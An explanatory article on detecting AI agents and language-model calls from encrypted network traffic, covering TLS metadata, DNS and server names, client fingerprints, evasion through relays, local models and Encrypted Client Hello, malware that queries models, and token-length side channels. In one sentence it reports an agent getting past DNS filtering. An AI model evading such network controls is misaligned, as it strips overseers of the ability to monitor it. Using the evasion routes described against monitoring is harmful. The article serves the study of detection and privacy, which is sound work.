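# Recognising AI agents from encrypted network traffic

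## What does encryption leave visible, and to whom?

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from encrypted communications without decrypting them. It uses the metadata that encryption leaves visible, namely the packets' addresses, sizes, directions, times and counts. Signals-intelligence agencies practised it on radio traffic long before the internet, and computer scientists have applied it to web browsing since around 2000.

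The newest target of traffic analysis is the AI agent, software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, has tools carry them out (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file) and reads the results. Most agents use a model on a model company's servers, so a working agent keeps sending encrypted data over the internet, across networks that other people run. Some of those people have ordinary reasons to examine this traffic. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of network traffic from working agents, cites a Microsoft report in which 58% of surveyed organisations were concerned about unsanctioned use of generative AI. The same traffic could help someone find out what a rival company's or a private person's agents are doing.

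### Packets, flows and TLS

Computers split the data they send over the internet into packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet starts with unencrypted headers, which the network needs to deliver it. These contain the IP addresses of the sending and receiving machines, the packet's length, and port numbers that identify the program at each end.

A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange over one connection. Network operators use a broader definition. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the standard for reporting flow data, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally these are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. This "5-tuple" covers only one direction,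 so a conversation makes two entries in an operator's log unless the software joins them. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in the same direction within a flow. Loading a web page typically produces a small outgoing burst (the request) and then a much larger incoming one.

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, divides it into a handshake, which authenticates the server and sets up shared keys, and a record protocol, which splits the data into records and encrypts each one separately. The client sends its first handshake message before any keys exist, so anyone on the path can read it, and it normally includes the server's name. TLS 1.3 encrypts the rest of the handshake once the server has replied with its half of the key exchange.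 A 2020 draft from the IRTF, a research body attached to the internet's standards organisation, lists the server name among the metadata that still leaks, along with DNS queries, which computers use to find the IP address for a name. Newer protocols can encrypt both if the two sides support them.

The length of the data leaks too, and the reason lies in how the ciphers work. The usual ones turn each byte of plaintext into one byte of ciphertext and append a tag of fixed size, which lets the receiver detect tampering. With AES-GCM, a common choice, the tag is 16 bytes. TLS adds one byte for the record's type and a five-byte header that gives the length in the clear. A 100-byte message therefore becomes a 122-byte record, and a 4,000-byte message a 4,022-byte record. An observer who subtracts 22 has the exact length of what the application handed over. (The application may have compressed or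 bundled its text beforehand, so the match with words on a screen is looser than the arithmetic suggests.)

Security researchers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel, and it can be enough to identify people. In *Identifying Website Users by TLS Traffic Analysis*, Pironti, Strub and Bhargavan (2012) combined TLS traffic analysis with public social-network profiles to work out precisely who was visiting major websites. A sender can obscure the lengths by padding the data with meaningless bytes before encryption. But Rescorla leaves others to decide when and how much to pad, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, does not pad by default, according to its manual (OpenSSL, 2017). Padding also doesn't change the timing of packets. To do that, the sender has to add delays or dummy traffic.

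Rescorla notes that traffic analysis is easiest when an observer has only a few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that offers a fixed catalogue. A language model has no fixed catalogue of answers, so most research on AI traffic tries to identify something coarser than the exact text, such as the model or the type of task.

### Tokens, streaming and the agent loop

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Each token takes a small but measurable time to compute, which depends on the model, the hardware and how many other customers the hardware is serving. A long answer therefore takes longer to generate than a short one.

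The service can send the answer once it is complete, or stream it by sending each piece as the model generates it. Chat products generally stream so that the reader can start at once. In the network traffic, a streamed answer appears as a long series of small packets instead of one compact download, and the spacing of the packets roughly follows the speed at which the model generates text. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). They attribute the traffic pattern to both the model, which affects how the response streams, and the kind of prompt, which affects how much the model writes and for how long. They caution that the gaps between packets include delays from the serving software and from the way it packs text into packets, as well as the time spent generating tokens.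 The sizes of the pieces can also reveal the lengths of individual tokens, a leak that has its own research literature.

An agent makes many such calls. It sends the task to the model, which returns an action. The agent's software runs the corresponding tool and sends the result back to the model, which returns the next action. This agent loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Li and colleagues show one run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which traffic surges near the start of each step. The traffic in a surge depends on the tool. When the agent fetched a web page, the recording showed a DNS lookup and a download from that site. When it searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's servers, because Claude Code delegates the search to them. The 3,114 runs that Li and colleagues recorded contain 276,417 two-way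 flows, or about 89 per run.

### The vantage points

How much of this an observer can see depends on its vantage point, the place on the path where it observes the traffic. In the table, a backbone interceptor taps the long-distance links between networks, and a content-delivery network is a company whose servers, spread over many cities, answer requests on behalf of its customers' websites.

| Observer | Sees | Does not see |
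|---|---|---|
| Local network (office or home router) | Each device separately; the addresses it contacts; usually server names and DNS lookups; the size, direction and time of every packet | Content, unless an organisation has set up its own devices for decryption; anything a device does without using the network |
| Internet provider | The same metadata for a subscriber's whole line, and who the subscriber is | Content; as a rule, which device behind the router sent a packet; traffic that stays inside the building |
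| Backbone interceptor | Metadata from a great many networks at once, on the links it taps | Content; traffic on other routes, which may include one direction of a conversation; the subscriber's name |
| Content-delivery network | For its own customers' sites, the visitor's address and, where it decrypts requests, their content | The visitor's traffic to all other sites |
| Cloud operator | Flows into and out of the machines it rents out; the customer's account; how hard the machines are working | Content of connections that end inside a customer's machine, short of inspecting the machine itself |
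| Model company | Prompts and answers in plain text; the account; the address from which each request came | Traffic between the agent and other sites, apart from results the agent passes back; calls to other companies' models; the user's address, if a relay (a server that forwards requests) stands between |

Traffic analysis matters most to the observers in the upper half. A model company already knows that somebody is calling its model and can read the conversation, but it cannot see the agent's downloads from other sites. If someone runs an agent at home, their internet provider can see both the encrypted model calls and the encrypted downloads. If the agent runs on a rented cloud machine instead, the provider sees only one connection to the cloud.

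Intelligence agencies value what encryption leaves visible because they can collect it at scale. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes, 2015) calls an attack passive if it accesses a flow without modifying it, and pervasive if it uses access at a large number of points in the network. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) includes correlating traffic and measuring packet sizes among the methods of such surveillance. *Monitoring message size to break privacy* (Pironti, 2014) lists size among the features that passive mass monitoring collects easily, and says that in practice hardly anyone had tried to hide it.

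Seeing a packet is one thing and keeping a record of it another. The flow records that Claise and colleagues standardised hold measured properties of a whole flow, such as its total bytes, and an operator may compute them from a sample of the packets. Experiments on AI traffic start from something much richer. Pouryousef and colleagues represent an exchange as the full list of its packets,

F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ)},

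with a time t, a size s and a direction d for each packet, and compute 176 statistics from the list. They also withhold the IP addresses from their imagined observer. A real provider is in nearly the opposite position, with every address to hand and perhaps only totals on file. Then there is the place of recording. They captured the one-to-one exchanges at the client's own network interface, and the traffic of agent teams on a loopback interface, a connection that never leaves the machine. Li and colleagues likewise recorded on the user's side. Results from either study should carry over to a local network more readily than to a tapped backbone link.

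### Four separate questions

"Detecting AI agents" covers four questions that need different evidence: whether a machine is calling a language model, which model is answering, whether an agent is at work, and what the agent is doing.

An observer can sometimes tell from the address alone that a machine is calling a model, because the large companies accept requests at well-known endpoints. The address seldom shows which model answers, since one endpoint may serve a dozen, so the observer has to infer that from the sizes and timing of the traffic. Knowing that a machine is calling a model, or which one, doesn't establish that an agent is running. A person typing into a chat window calls a model, and so does a script that translates product descriptions every night. Conversely, an agent may never contact a model company if it uses a self-hosted model, which runs on machines its user owns or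 rents. Even confidently identifying an agent doesn't reveal whether it is fixing a bug or breaking into a website.

Experiments usually study one question by assuming the answers to others. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that their observer can already split a recording into individual exchanges. Their classifier then assigns each exchange to one of the language models in its training data, with no category for traffic that doesn't come from a language model.

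### The inheritance from website fingerprinting

Almost all the methods come from website fingerprinting. Fingerprinting means using labelled examples to match a traffic pattern to a known model, agent, website or task. To fingerprint websites, the observer lists pages, visits each one many times, records the encrypted traffic and trains a classifier on the recordings. The classifier then assigns another user's traffic to a page on the list. This works because each page consists of text, images and scripts with their own sizes, which the browser requests in a fairly stable order. *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014) describes the standard setting, in which the observer sits between a user and a privacy proxy and sees only the timing, direction and size of packets.

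The hardest target was Tor, a network that sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' relays and packs it into cells of equal size. According to *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017), the first attack on Tor reached an average accuracy of only 3% over 775 websites, compared with about 0.13% for blind guessing. Panchenko and colleagues improved on it, and Wang and Goldberg later passed 90% for 1,000 sites. For ordinary encrypted browsing, *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* reports 90% accuracy in telling apart pages of the same website, enough to expose medical conditions and legal affairs. That figure varied by as much as 17% depending on the experimenters' assumptions about caching and cookies. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) then used deep learning, in which neural networks find useful patterns in the packet sequence without hand-picked features.

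Researchers studying agent traffic have adopted these tools directly. Eight of the 13 classifiers that Li and colleagues tested were built for websites. The tools' weaknesses carry over too. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested website-fingerprinting attacks against defences, with several browser tabs open, with traffic that had changed since training, and with few training examples. Methods that exceed 90% in controlled settings proved hard to apply directly in practice, where these difficulties occur together.

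### Closed worlds, open worlds and how to score a detector

In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to a class that the classifier has trained on, and the natural score is accuracy, the share of traces labelled correctly. An open-world test adds traces from classes that the detector never saw, so it must also recognise traffic that belongs to none of the classes it knows. *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* reports the criticism that closed worlds are artificial, but argues that they still allow a fair comparison between attacks, though they cannot show whether an attack would succeed in the real world. A closed world is sometimes realistic. *How Unique is Your .onion?* uses one for Tor's hidden websites, which are few enough for an attacker to fingerprint them all. An internet provider faces an open world, because its customers run software that no researcher has labelled.

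Evaluating detection requires finer measures than accuracy. Li and colleagues tested whether classifiers could identify the runs in which an agent was doing something malicious. The test set had 20 malicious and 189 benign runs, all from tasks that also appeared in training. The rates they report for the Deep Fingerprinting classifier correspond to 17 malicious runs caught, three missed, and two false alarms.

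| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of malicious runs that the detector finds | 17 / 20 | 0.850 |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 17 / 19 | 0.895 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.895 × 0.850 / (0.895 + 0.850) | 0.872 |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign runs that the detector flags | 2 / 189 | 0.011 |
| Accuracy | Share of all runs with the right label | (17 + 187) / 209 | 0.976 |
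| Balanced accuracy | Average of the recall for each class | (0.850 + 0.989) / 2 | 0.920 |

Accuracy is the least informative row in the table. AWF, another of the website classifiers, scored 0.904 but caught only three of the 20 malicious runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored the same, because it would have labelled all 189 benign runs correctly. All 13 classifiers exceeded 0.9 in accuracy, yet seven missed more than half of the malicious runs. Each malicious run changes recall by five percentage points, so small differences between the better classifiers mean little.

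Studies also report different pairs of scores. *WFDefProxy* (2021) uses the true-positive rate (another name for recall) and the false-positive rate, while *Deep Fingerprinting* uses precision and recall. The choice matters because precision, unlike the false-positive rate, depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is in the traffic examined. In this test, nearly one run in ten was malicious. If one in a thousand were, the same detector would have the same recall and false-positive rate but would raise more than ten false alarms for every correct one.

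## How can an observer tell that a machine is calling a language model?

An observer can usually tell from where the connection goes. Programs reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes requests from software instead of people. OpenAI's API is at api.openai.com, and the one for Google's Gemini models is at generativelanguage.googleapis.com. No ordinary website uses those names, so an observer who can read them only has to check them against a list. This is harder when encryption hides the name, when the program reaches the model through another company, or when the list is out of date.

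### One call, step by step

Suppose a Python script on an office laptop sends a prompt to an OpenAI model. The laptop first needs an IP address for api.openai.com, so it sends a query to a DNS resolver, a server that looks up names. Traditional DNS sends both the query and the answer in plain text, so anyone on the path can read the full name. Whoever runs the resolver, typically the employer or the internet provider, can read it too.

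A lookup is good evidence that some program on the laptop is about to contact OpenAI, but it doesn't show how often, because the laptop stores the answer and reuses it for a while. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, present a detector for unapproved AI agents on Windows computers, and on their test machine Windows stored such names for one to five minutes. A program can also send hundreds of requests over one connection after a single lookup. Some organisations use the resolver to block services as well as to log them, but the blocking can fail. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had got past DNS filtering, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

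The laptop then opens a connection to the address it received. The address stays visible, and public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses. An address held by a model company is nearly as informative as the name, but one held by a content-delivery network shows only that the laptop is contacting one of that network's many customers.

Next comes the TLS handshake. Its readable first message, the ClientHello, gives the observer a second look at the name, and this time the name belongs to a particular connection. That makes it better evidence than the lookup, because a program can look up a name and never connect. (TLS 1.2, the older version, also sends the server's certificate in plain text, and the certificate lists the server's names.)

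The script then sends its request. The encrypted part includes the prompt, the name of the model, the customer's secret key and the path, which is the part of the web address that selects a function. The observer sees one burst of data go out and another come back. The name api.openai.com doesn't prove that a model is answering, because OpenAI's API also stores files and messages.

### The client's fingerprint

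The ClientHello also lists the encryption methods and optional features that the client supports. These lists differ between TLS libraries, so they give some indication of what kind of program is calling.

JA3, which engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, condenses parts of a client's first TLS message into a short identifier. It writes out five items (the TLS version, cipher suites, extensions, elliptic curves and curve point formats) as numbers, in the order the client sent them, and hashes the result into 32 characters. Two programs that use the same version of the same library with the same settings normally get the same JA3, whichever sites they visit. In 2023 Chrome began to shuffle the order of its TLS extensions, which gave a single browser a different JA3 on almost every connection. JA4, which the security company FoxIO released later that year, sorts the lists before hashing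 them. It also starts with a readable part, such as "t13d1516h2", which describes a TLS 1.3 connection over TCP to a named server, in which the client offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions and proposed the HTTP/2 protocol.

Neither method detects AI. A Python script that calls a model has the same fingerprint as a Python script that downloads exchange rates, if both use the same library. The fingerprint becomes useful when combined with the name. A connection to ChatGPT's website with Chrome's fingerprint probably comes from a person, while a connection to api.openai.com with a Python library's fingerprint comes from a program. Canale and Soulis argue that a network observer cannot distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script when both call the same provider. A fingerprint can separate them, but only if they use different libraries. It is weak evidence in other cases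 too, because many desktop AI applications contain Chrome's engine and may look like a browser, and because a program can copy another program's list.

### Routes to a model

The laptop in the example connected to the company that makes the model. Many programs don't, so the name on their connections belongs to someone else. The table lists the routes that Canale and Soulis describe. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run.

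| Route | Examples | Name on the connection | What the name establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party API | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral | The model company's own, usually fixed and well known | A call to that company, though seldom which model |
| Cloud reseller | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock | A name under the cloud company's domain, sometimes with a part unique to the customer | A call to the reseller's AI service, if the observer recognises the pattern |
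| Aggregator, which sells many companies' models through one API | OpenRouter | The aggregator's | Probably a model call, but not whose model |
| Inference platform, which runs open-weight models for customers | Groq, Together AI, Fireworks AI | The platform's | Probably a call to one of the models it hosts |
| Coding tool with its own servers | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | The tool maker's | Use of the tool, by a person or an agent |
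| Gateway, which manages requests on their way to a provider | Portkey, Cloudflare AI Gateway; LiteLLM, if self-hosted | The gateway company's, or one the user's organisation chose | A likely model call if the gateway is a known service; otherwise very little |
| Relay that offers a provider's API under another domain | Resellers of OpenAI-compatible APIs | Any name at all | Nothing, unless the relay is on the observer's list |
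| Local runtime, which runs a model on the user's own machine | Ollama, LM Studio | None, because the traffic doesn't leave the machine | Nothing |

Canale and Soulis compiled a catalogue of 184 endpoint entries, each of them a host name, a family of host names or a range of addresses. Only 50 are in the category for model providers, which also includes cloud services such as Azure OpenAI. Another 29 are for inference platforms, 28 for chat assistants on the web, 25 for aggregators and 24 for developer tools. An observer who looked only for the model providers would use a little over a quarter of the catalogue, but might miss less than three quarters of the traffic, because entries aren't weighted by use and a few large companies may well receive most of the calls.

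The catalogue has just seven entries for relays, all publicly known resellers. Anyone with a server and a domain name can set up another, and a list can't include a relay its compilers haven't heard of. Commercial tools have the same limit. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps compares organisations' traffic logs with a list of more than 31,000 applications, and it cannot discover an application that isn't on the list. Most agents let the user switch routes by changing a single setting, so a machine that stops contacting OpenAI may still be using OpenAI's models through another route.

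Lists also go out of date. Anthropic documents the IPv4 and IPv6 address ranges that it reserves for its API. An early version of the catalogue lacked the IPv6 range and still marked the IPv4 range as unverified after somebody had checked it. An observer who relied on that list and couldn't see hostnames would have missed every call to Anthropic over IPv6.

### Why shared addresses blur the picture

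A content-delivery network serves many customers' sites from the same IP addresses. When a laptop connects to one of these addresses, the server uses the name in the ClientHello to choose which site to provide. An observer who has only the address can't tell whether the laptop is calling a model or loading a newspaper.

A host's name can also be ambiguous. Eight hosts in Canale and Soulis' catalogue also serve non-AI traffic. One is huggingface.co, where people share and run open-weight models but also download datasets. Their detector assigns at most low confidence to a finding based only on a connection to such a host. It assigns medium confidence to a connection to Anthropic's reserved address range, even without a name, because the range has no other use.

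Network operators can resolve some of this ambiguity by logging DNS answers. If a laptop looks up api.openai.com and connects to the returned address a second later, the operator can reasonably attach that name to the connection. Canale and Soulis' detector does much the same on the computer itself, using the names that Windows has recently looked up. The method works well when only one service uses the address, but it can pick the wrong name when several share it, because the laptop may have looked up two of them within the same few minutes.

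Whether a service has its own IP address range matters most in searches of old records, because traditional flow records don't include server names. A provider that kept only these records could search last month's traffic for calls to Anthropic's reserved range, but it couldn't identify calls to a service behind a shared content-delivery network unless it had also kept its DNS logs.

### Encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello

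Two newer protocols, DNS over TLS (standardised in 2016) and DNS over HTTPS (2018), hide the name from observers on the path by encrypting the lookup sent to the resolver. The resolver still has to read the name to answer. If someone uses their internet provider's resolver, the provider can still see the names they look up. If they choose another company's resolver, that company sees the names instead.

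Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name in the TLS handshake. The server's operator publishes an encryption key in DNS, and the client uses it to encrypt its real ClientHello, which includes the server name. The client then places the encrypted message inside an outer ClientHello with a public name that doesn't identify the site, such as one that a content-delivery network uses for all its customers. The content-delivery network decrypts the inner message and connects the client to the right site. An observer can still compute a fingerprint from the outer message.

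Each protocol is of little use without the other:

| | Ordinary ClientHello | Encrypted Client Hello |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary DNS** | Name visible in the lookup and in the handshake | Name visible in the lookup |
| **Encrypted DNS** | Name visible in the handshake | No real name visible; the address remains |

ECH is now a published standard, and Canale and Soulis quote its warning that ECH "is not in itself sufficient to protect the identity of the server" while DNS queries or server addresses remain visible. In effect, the two protocols hide a service among the other services at its address. A model company behind a large content-delivery network shares its addresses with many other services, which makes calls to it harder to identify. If a company reserves a range of addresses for its API, an observer can identify calls to it from the address, even when both protocols work perfectly.

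Browsers have adopted encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) faster than other software. Firefox made encrypted DNS the default for users in the United States in 2020, and both Chrome and Firefox turned on ECH in 2023. Cloudflare, one of the largest content-delivery networks, supports ECH for its customers' sites. But most agents aren't browsers, and a browser's encrypted DNS doesn't cover other programs. Programs in Python or Node.js normally leave lookups to the operating system, so the computer's DNS settings decide whether those lookups are encrypted. Many programs rely on OpenSSL for TLS, and no OpenSSL release up to the end of 2025 supported ECH. Even once a library supports it, each program has to move to the new version and fetch the server's key.

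The share of browsers or websites that support ECH is therefore a poor guide to how many agents it protects. Anyone can check whether a model endpoint publishes an ECH key, because the key is in public DNS, but only the company decrypting the handshakes can directly count how many callers use it. Because the libraries have been slow to add ECH support, an observer in 2026 can probably still read the server name in most calls from agents to the big model companies.

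### When malware calls a model

Malware that queries language models is a practical test of this kind of evidence, because its operators want to stay hidden and investigators often publish how they found it. If calls to a model endpoint were conspicuous, they should have led investigators to some of these programs.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found a program it named LAMEHUG in emails to government bodies. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025), the program used Hugging Face's API to query Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from China's Alibaba. The model turned written descriptions into Windows commands, which the program ran to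 collect documents and details of the computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, confirms that both names refer to the same program. LAMEHUG was the first malware that Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

CERT-UA detected the campaign on 10 July after reports of malicious emails, according to CyberInsider's *Russian hackers deploy semi-autonomous AI-powered malware in Ukraine*. The network traffic would have been a weak clue, because Hugging Face has so many legitimate users. The program also posed as an image generator and took the user through prompts for pictures while it fetched its commands in the background. One would expect an image generator to contact Hugging Face, though the malware's makers may or may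 not have chosen the disguise for that reason. The attackers' own control servers were on legitimate sites that they had broken into, so those addresses may not have looked suspicious either.

LAMEHUG also lacked an agent loop. According to Google, the program ran the model's commands blindly and sent the results to the attackers rather than back to the model.

Two further programs that Google analysed called Google's Gemini API. PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, requested code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus software, and one variant prompted the model every hour to rewrite the whole program. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not compromise a victim's machine. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, which requested source code from Gemini, then compiled and ran it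 in memory. That code downloaded a second piece of malware, sometimes from the content-delivery network of the chat service Discord.

Google thinks HONESTCUE's use of AI was probably meant to undermine network-based detection as well as the inspection of files. Part of the malware arrives in an encrypted answer from Google, so a network filter that blocks known bad addresses wouldn't block it. Even someone who could read the prompts would see only requests for short, ordinary-looking programs, which Google notes wouldn't seem malicious without context. Google's evidence comes from malware samples that a single user submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, perhaps to see whether antivirus products would catch them.

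PROMPTSPY, an Android program discovered by the security company ESET, comes much closer to an agent. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how it repeatedly sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, receives an action such as a tap or a swipe with its coordinates, and carries it out. Its requests go to generativelanguage.googleapis.com, as would those of any legitimate app with a Gemini feature. The unusual connection it keeps open to the attackers' server is probably more useful to someone watching the network, although it would suggest spyware in general and not AI.

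Attackers can also avoid contacting a model company directly by using an intermediary or running their own model. Google's May report warns that gateways and aggregators can mask individual users' traffic patterns from model companies' monitoring, but adds that the companies can analyse network data associated with these services to disrupt the misuse. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a group that Google links to China, hosted a local model in compromised cloud environments during a campaign against American medical facilities. According to a statement in DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, this let the group avoid monitoring by commercial providers. Its calls to that model would not have matched any list of model companies' endpoints.

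Google's analysts worry about open models for a related reason. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, but it has no such control over an open-weight model on another company's platform. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Billy Leonard, a technical lead in Google's threat intelligence group, said his team was closely watching PROMPTSTEAL's reliance on such a model.

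None of these accounts describes a discovery made through a connection to a model endpoint. The sample is biased, since it omits any program that hid successfully behind such a connection. But this bias weakens the case for network evidence, because network evidence failed to expose the missing programs.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) shows that a server's name alone can mislead an observer. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders were investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had kept their access for several months. They found that some programming tools on the victim's computers had loaded malicious libraries. By searching for other tools with unusual libraries, they found a backdoor that communicated through OpenAI's API. The attackers left encrypted commands there, and the backdoor collected them, ran them on the computer and posted the encrypted results as new messages.

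Microsoft then published a search that lists which programs on an organisation's computers connect to api.openai.com, on how many days and from how many machines. It could well expose a similar backdoor, because a tool that has no reason to contact OpenAI would stand out. But the search uses information from the computers themselves about which program opened each connection. An internet provider doesn't have that information, so the victim's machines would have looked to it like customers of OpenAI.

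A machine can connect to api.openai.com without calling a language model. OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed one account that had made such connections and found that it had never used a model. An observer who relied on the domain name would have wrongly reported a model call, and only the size and timing of the packets could have given them a reason to doubt it.

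## What do streamed tokens give away?

Packets from a model company's server can reveal more than the server's name does, because a streamed answer arrives in pieces and the length of each piece stays visible. In 2024 and 2025, several groups of researchers used those lengths and the time between packets to work out what people were discussing with chatbots, and some recovered parts of the text.

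### From packet size to token length

Cloudflare, which runs language models for customers alongside its content-delivery network, published a small example in March 2024. One packet of 95 bytes carried the token "Port", and another of 93 bytes carried "ug". "Port" has four characters and "ug" has two, so 91 bytes of each packet were something else: the fixed overhead of the encryption and the labels that the service wraps around every token. If s is the size of the packet and h is this overhead, the length of the token is

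t = s − h

which gives 95 − 91 = 4 and 93 − 91 = 2.

An eavesdropper can't read "Port" and has to find h some other way. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, the paper that revealed the leak, suggest two. The eavesdropper can open an account with the service and compare its packets with the text, or can assume that the smallest packet in a stream holds a single character. In Cloudflare's example that packet would measure 92 bytes. (Strictly speaking, t is a number of bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, but most Chinese characters take three.)

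Some services made it easier still. With each new token, ChatGPT's website sent the whole answer so far, so every message was slightly longer than the one before. The overhead then cancels out, and the length of token i is the difference between two successive messages:

tᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁

If three messages measure 300, 305 and 313 bytes, the last two tokens are five and eight characters long, whatever the overhead. The messages eventually became too large for a single packet and continued into the next, but in a regular pattern that Weiss and colleagues could reverse. They tested 16 services from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Eleven leaked token lengths and three more possibly did. The exceptions were GitHub Copilot and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

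### From lengths to sentences

Weiss and colleagues give the example "I need more details about your rash." An eavesdropper would see it as the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. The token for a word usually includes the space before it, so "need" counts as five characters. Even "a" counts as two, so a one-character token in the middle of an answer is almost certainly a punctuation mark. The attack uses these marks to split the stream into rough sentences.

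The lengths still don't determine the words, even when only two are missing. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second, could be any of nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences.

Weiss and colleagues therefore trained T5, an existing language model, to translate sequences of token lengths into English, after adding a new symbol to its vocabulary for each length. One copy of the model reconstructs the opening of an answer. A second copy reconstructs each later segment, using the reconstruction of the previous segment as context. Knowing that one sentence is about applying itch cream, for example, makes the next sentence easier to guess. Each copy produces several candidates, and the attack keeps the one the model rates most probable.

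Weiss and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to about 570,000 general enquiries to train their model, keeping 10,000 for testing. The attack depends on phrases that chatbots use repeatedly, particularly at the start of an answer ("Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for..."). When the researchers trained the same model on ordinary web text instead, its success rate on the openings of answers fell from 54.5% to about 5%.

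Their abstract reports that they accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%, but the detailed results show that these figures apply only to the opening segment. For whole answers, the attack inferred the topic in 38% of cases and accurately reconstructed 5.5%. It recovered fewer than three answers in a thousand character for character. Slightly lower versions of the abstract's figures, 27% and 53%, also circulate. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites the 27%.

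"Inferred the topic" is also a generous description. It means that a program which compares the meaning of two texts scored the reconstruction above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One original sentence said that certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity. The reconstruction said that they can help with weight loss and inflammation, and it passed with 0.53. An eavesdropper would have learned that somebody was asking about food, and would have been misled about why. (At the other extreme, a sentence about cider in Normandy came out as one about coral bleaching.)

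Those results come from token lengths that the researchers computed from text. On captured traffic, the topic rate for openings was 38% for ChatGPT's website, 53% for the custom chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot, even though the model had trained only on GPT-4's answers from another source. At busy times, when the servers sent some tokens together, the rates fell to 36%, 50% and 30%. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs at all hours, and the rate there was 18%. Agents normally use an API, so the 18% rate is the closest to their situation.

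### Recognising a chosen subject

An observer such as a police force or a censor might only want to know who is asking about a particular subject, and a classifier can look for that without recovering the text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this on 28 models from the major providers.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic to detect. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to enquiries about the history of the law, and sent each one 100 times to every model. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical, because a provider might otherwise have returned a stored answer. For each response, they recorded only the sizes of the encrypted records and the times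 between them.

They tried three kinds of classifier: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order; and an adapted version of BERT, a language model, which received each size and each delay as if it were a word. In every trial they held back 20 of the 100 phrasings, so the classifiers had to recognise the subject in questions they hadn't trained on.

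McDonald and Bar Or score the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Blind guessing would score about 50%, because nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. The best classifier reached 97% or more for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text says 17 exceeded 98%, but its table has 13 at or above that level.) The table below gives a selection of the results, with the precision they project if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering.

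| Model and provider | Tokens per network message | Best score | Projected precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1 | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
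| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

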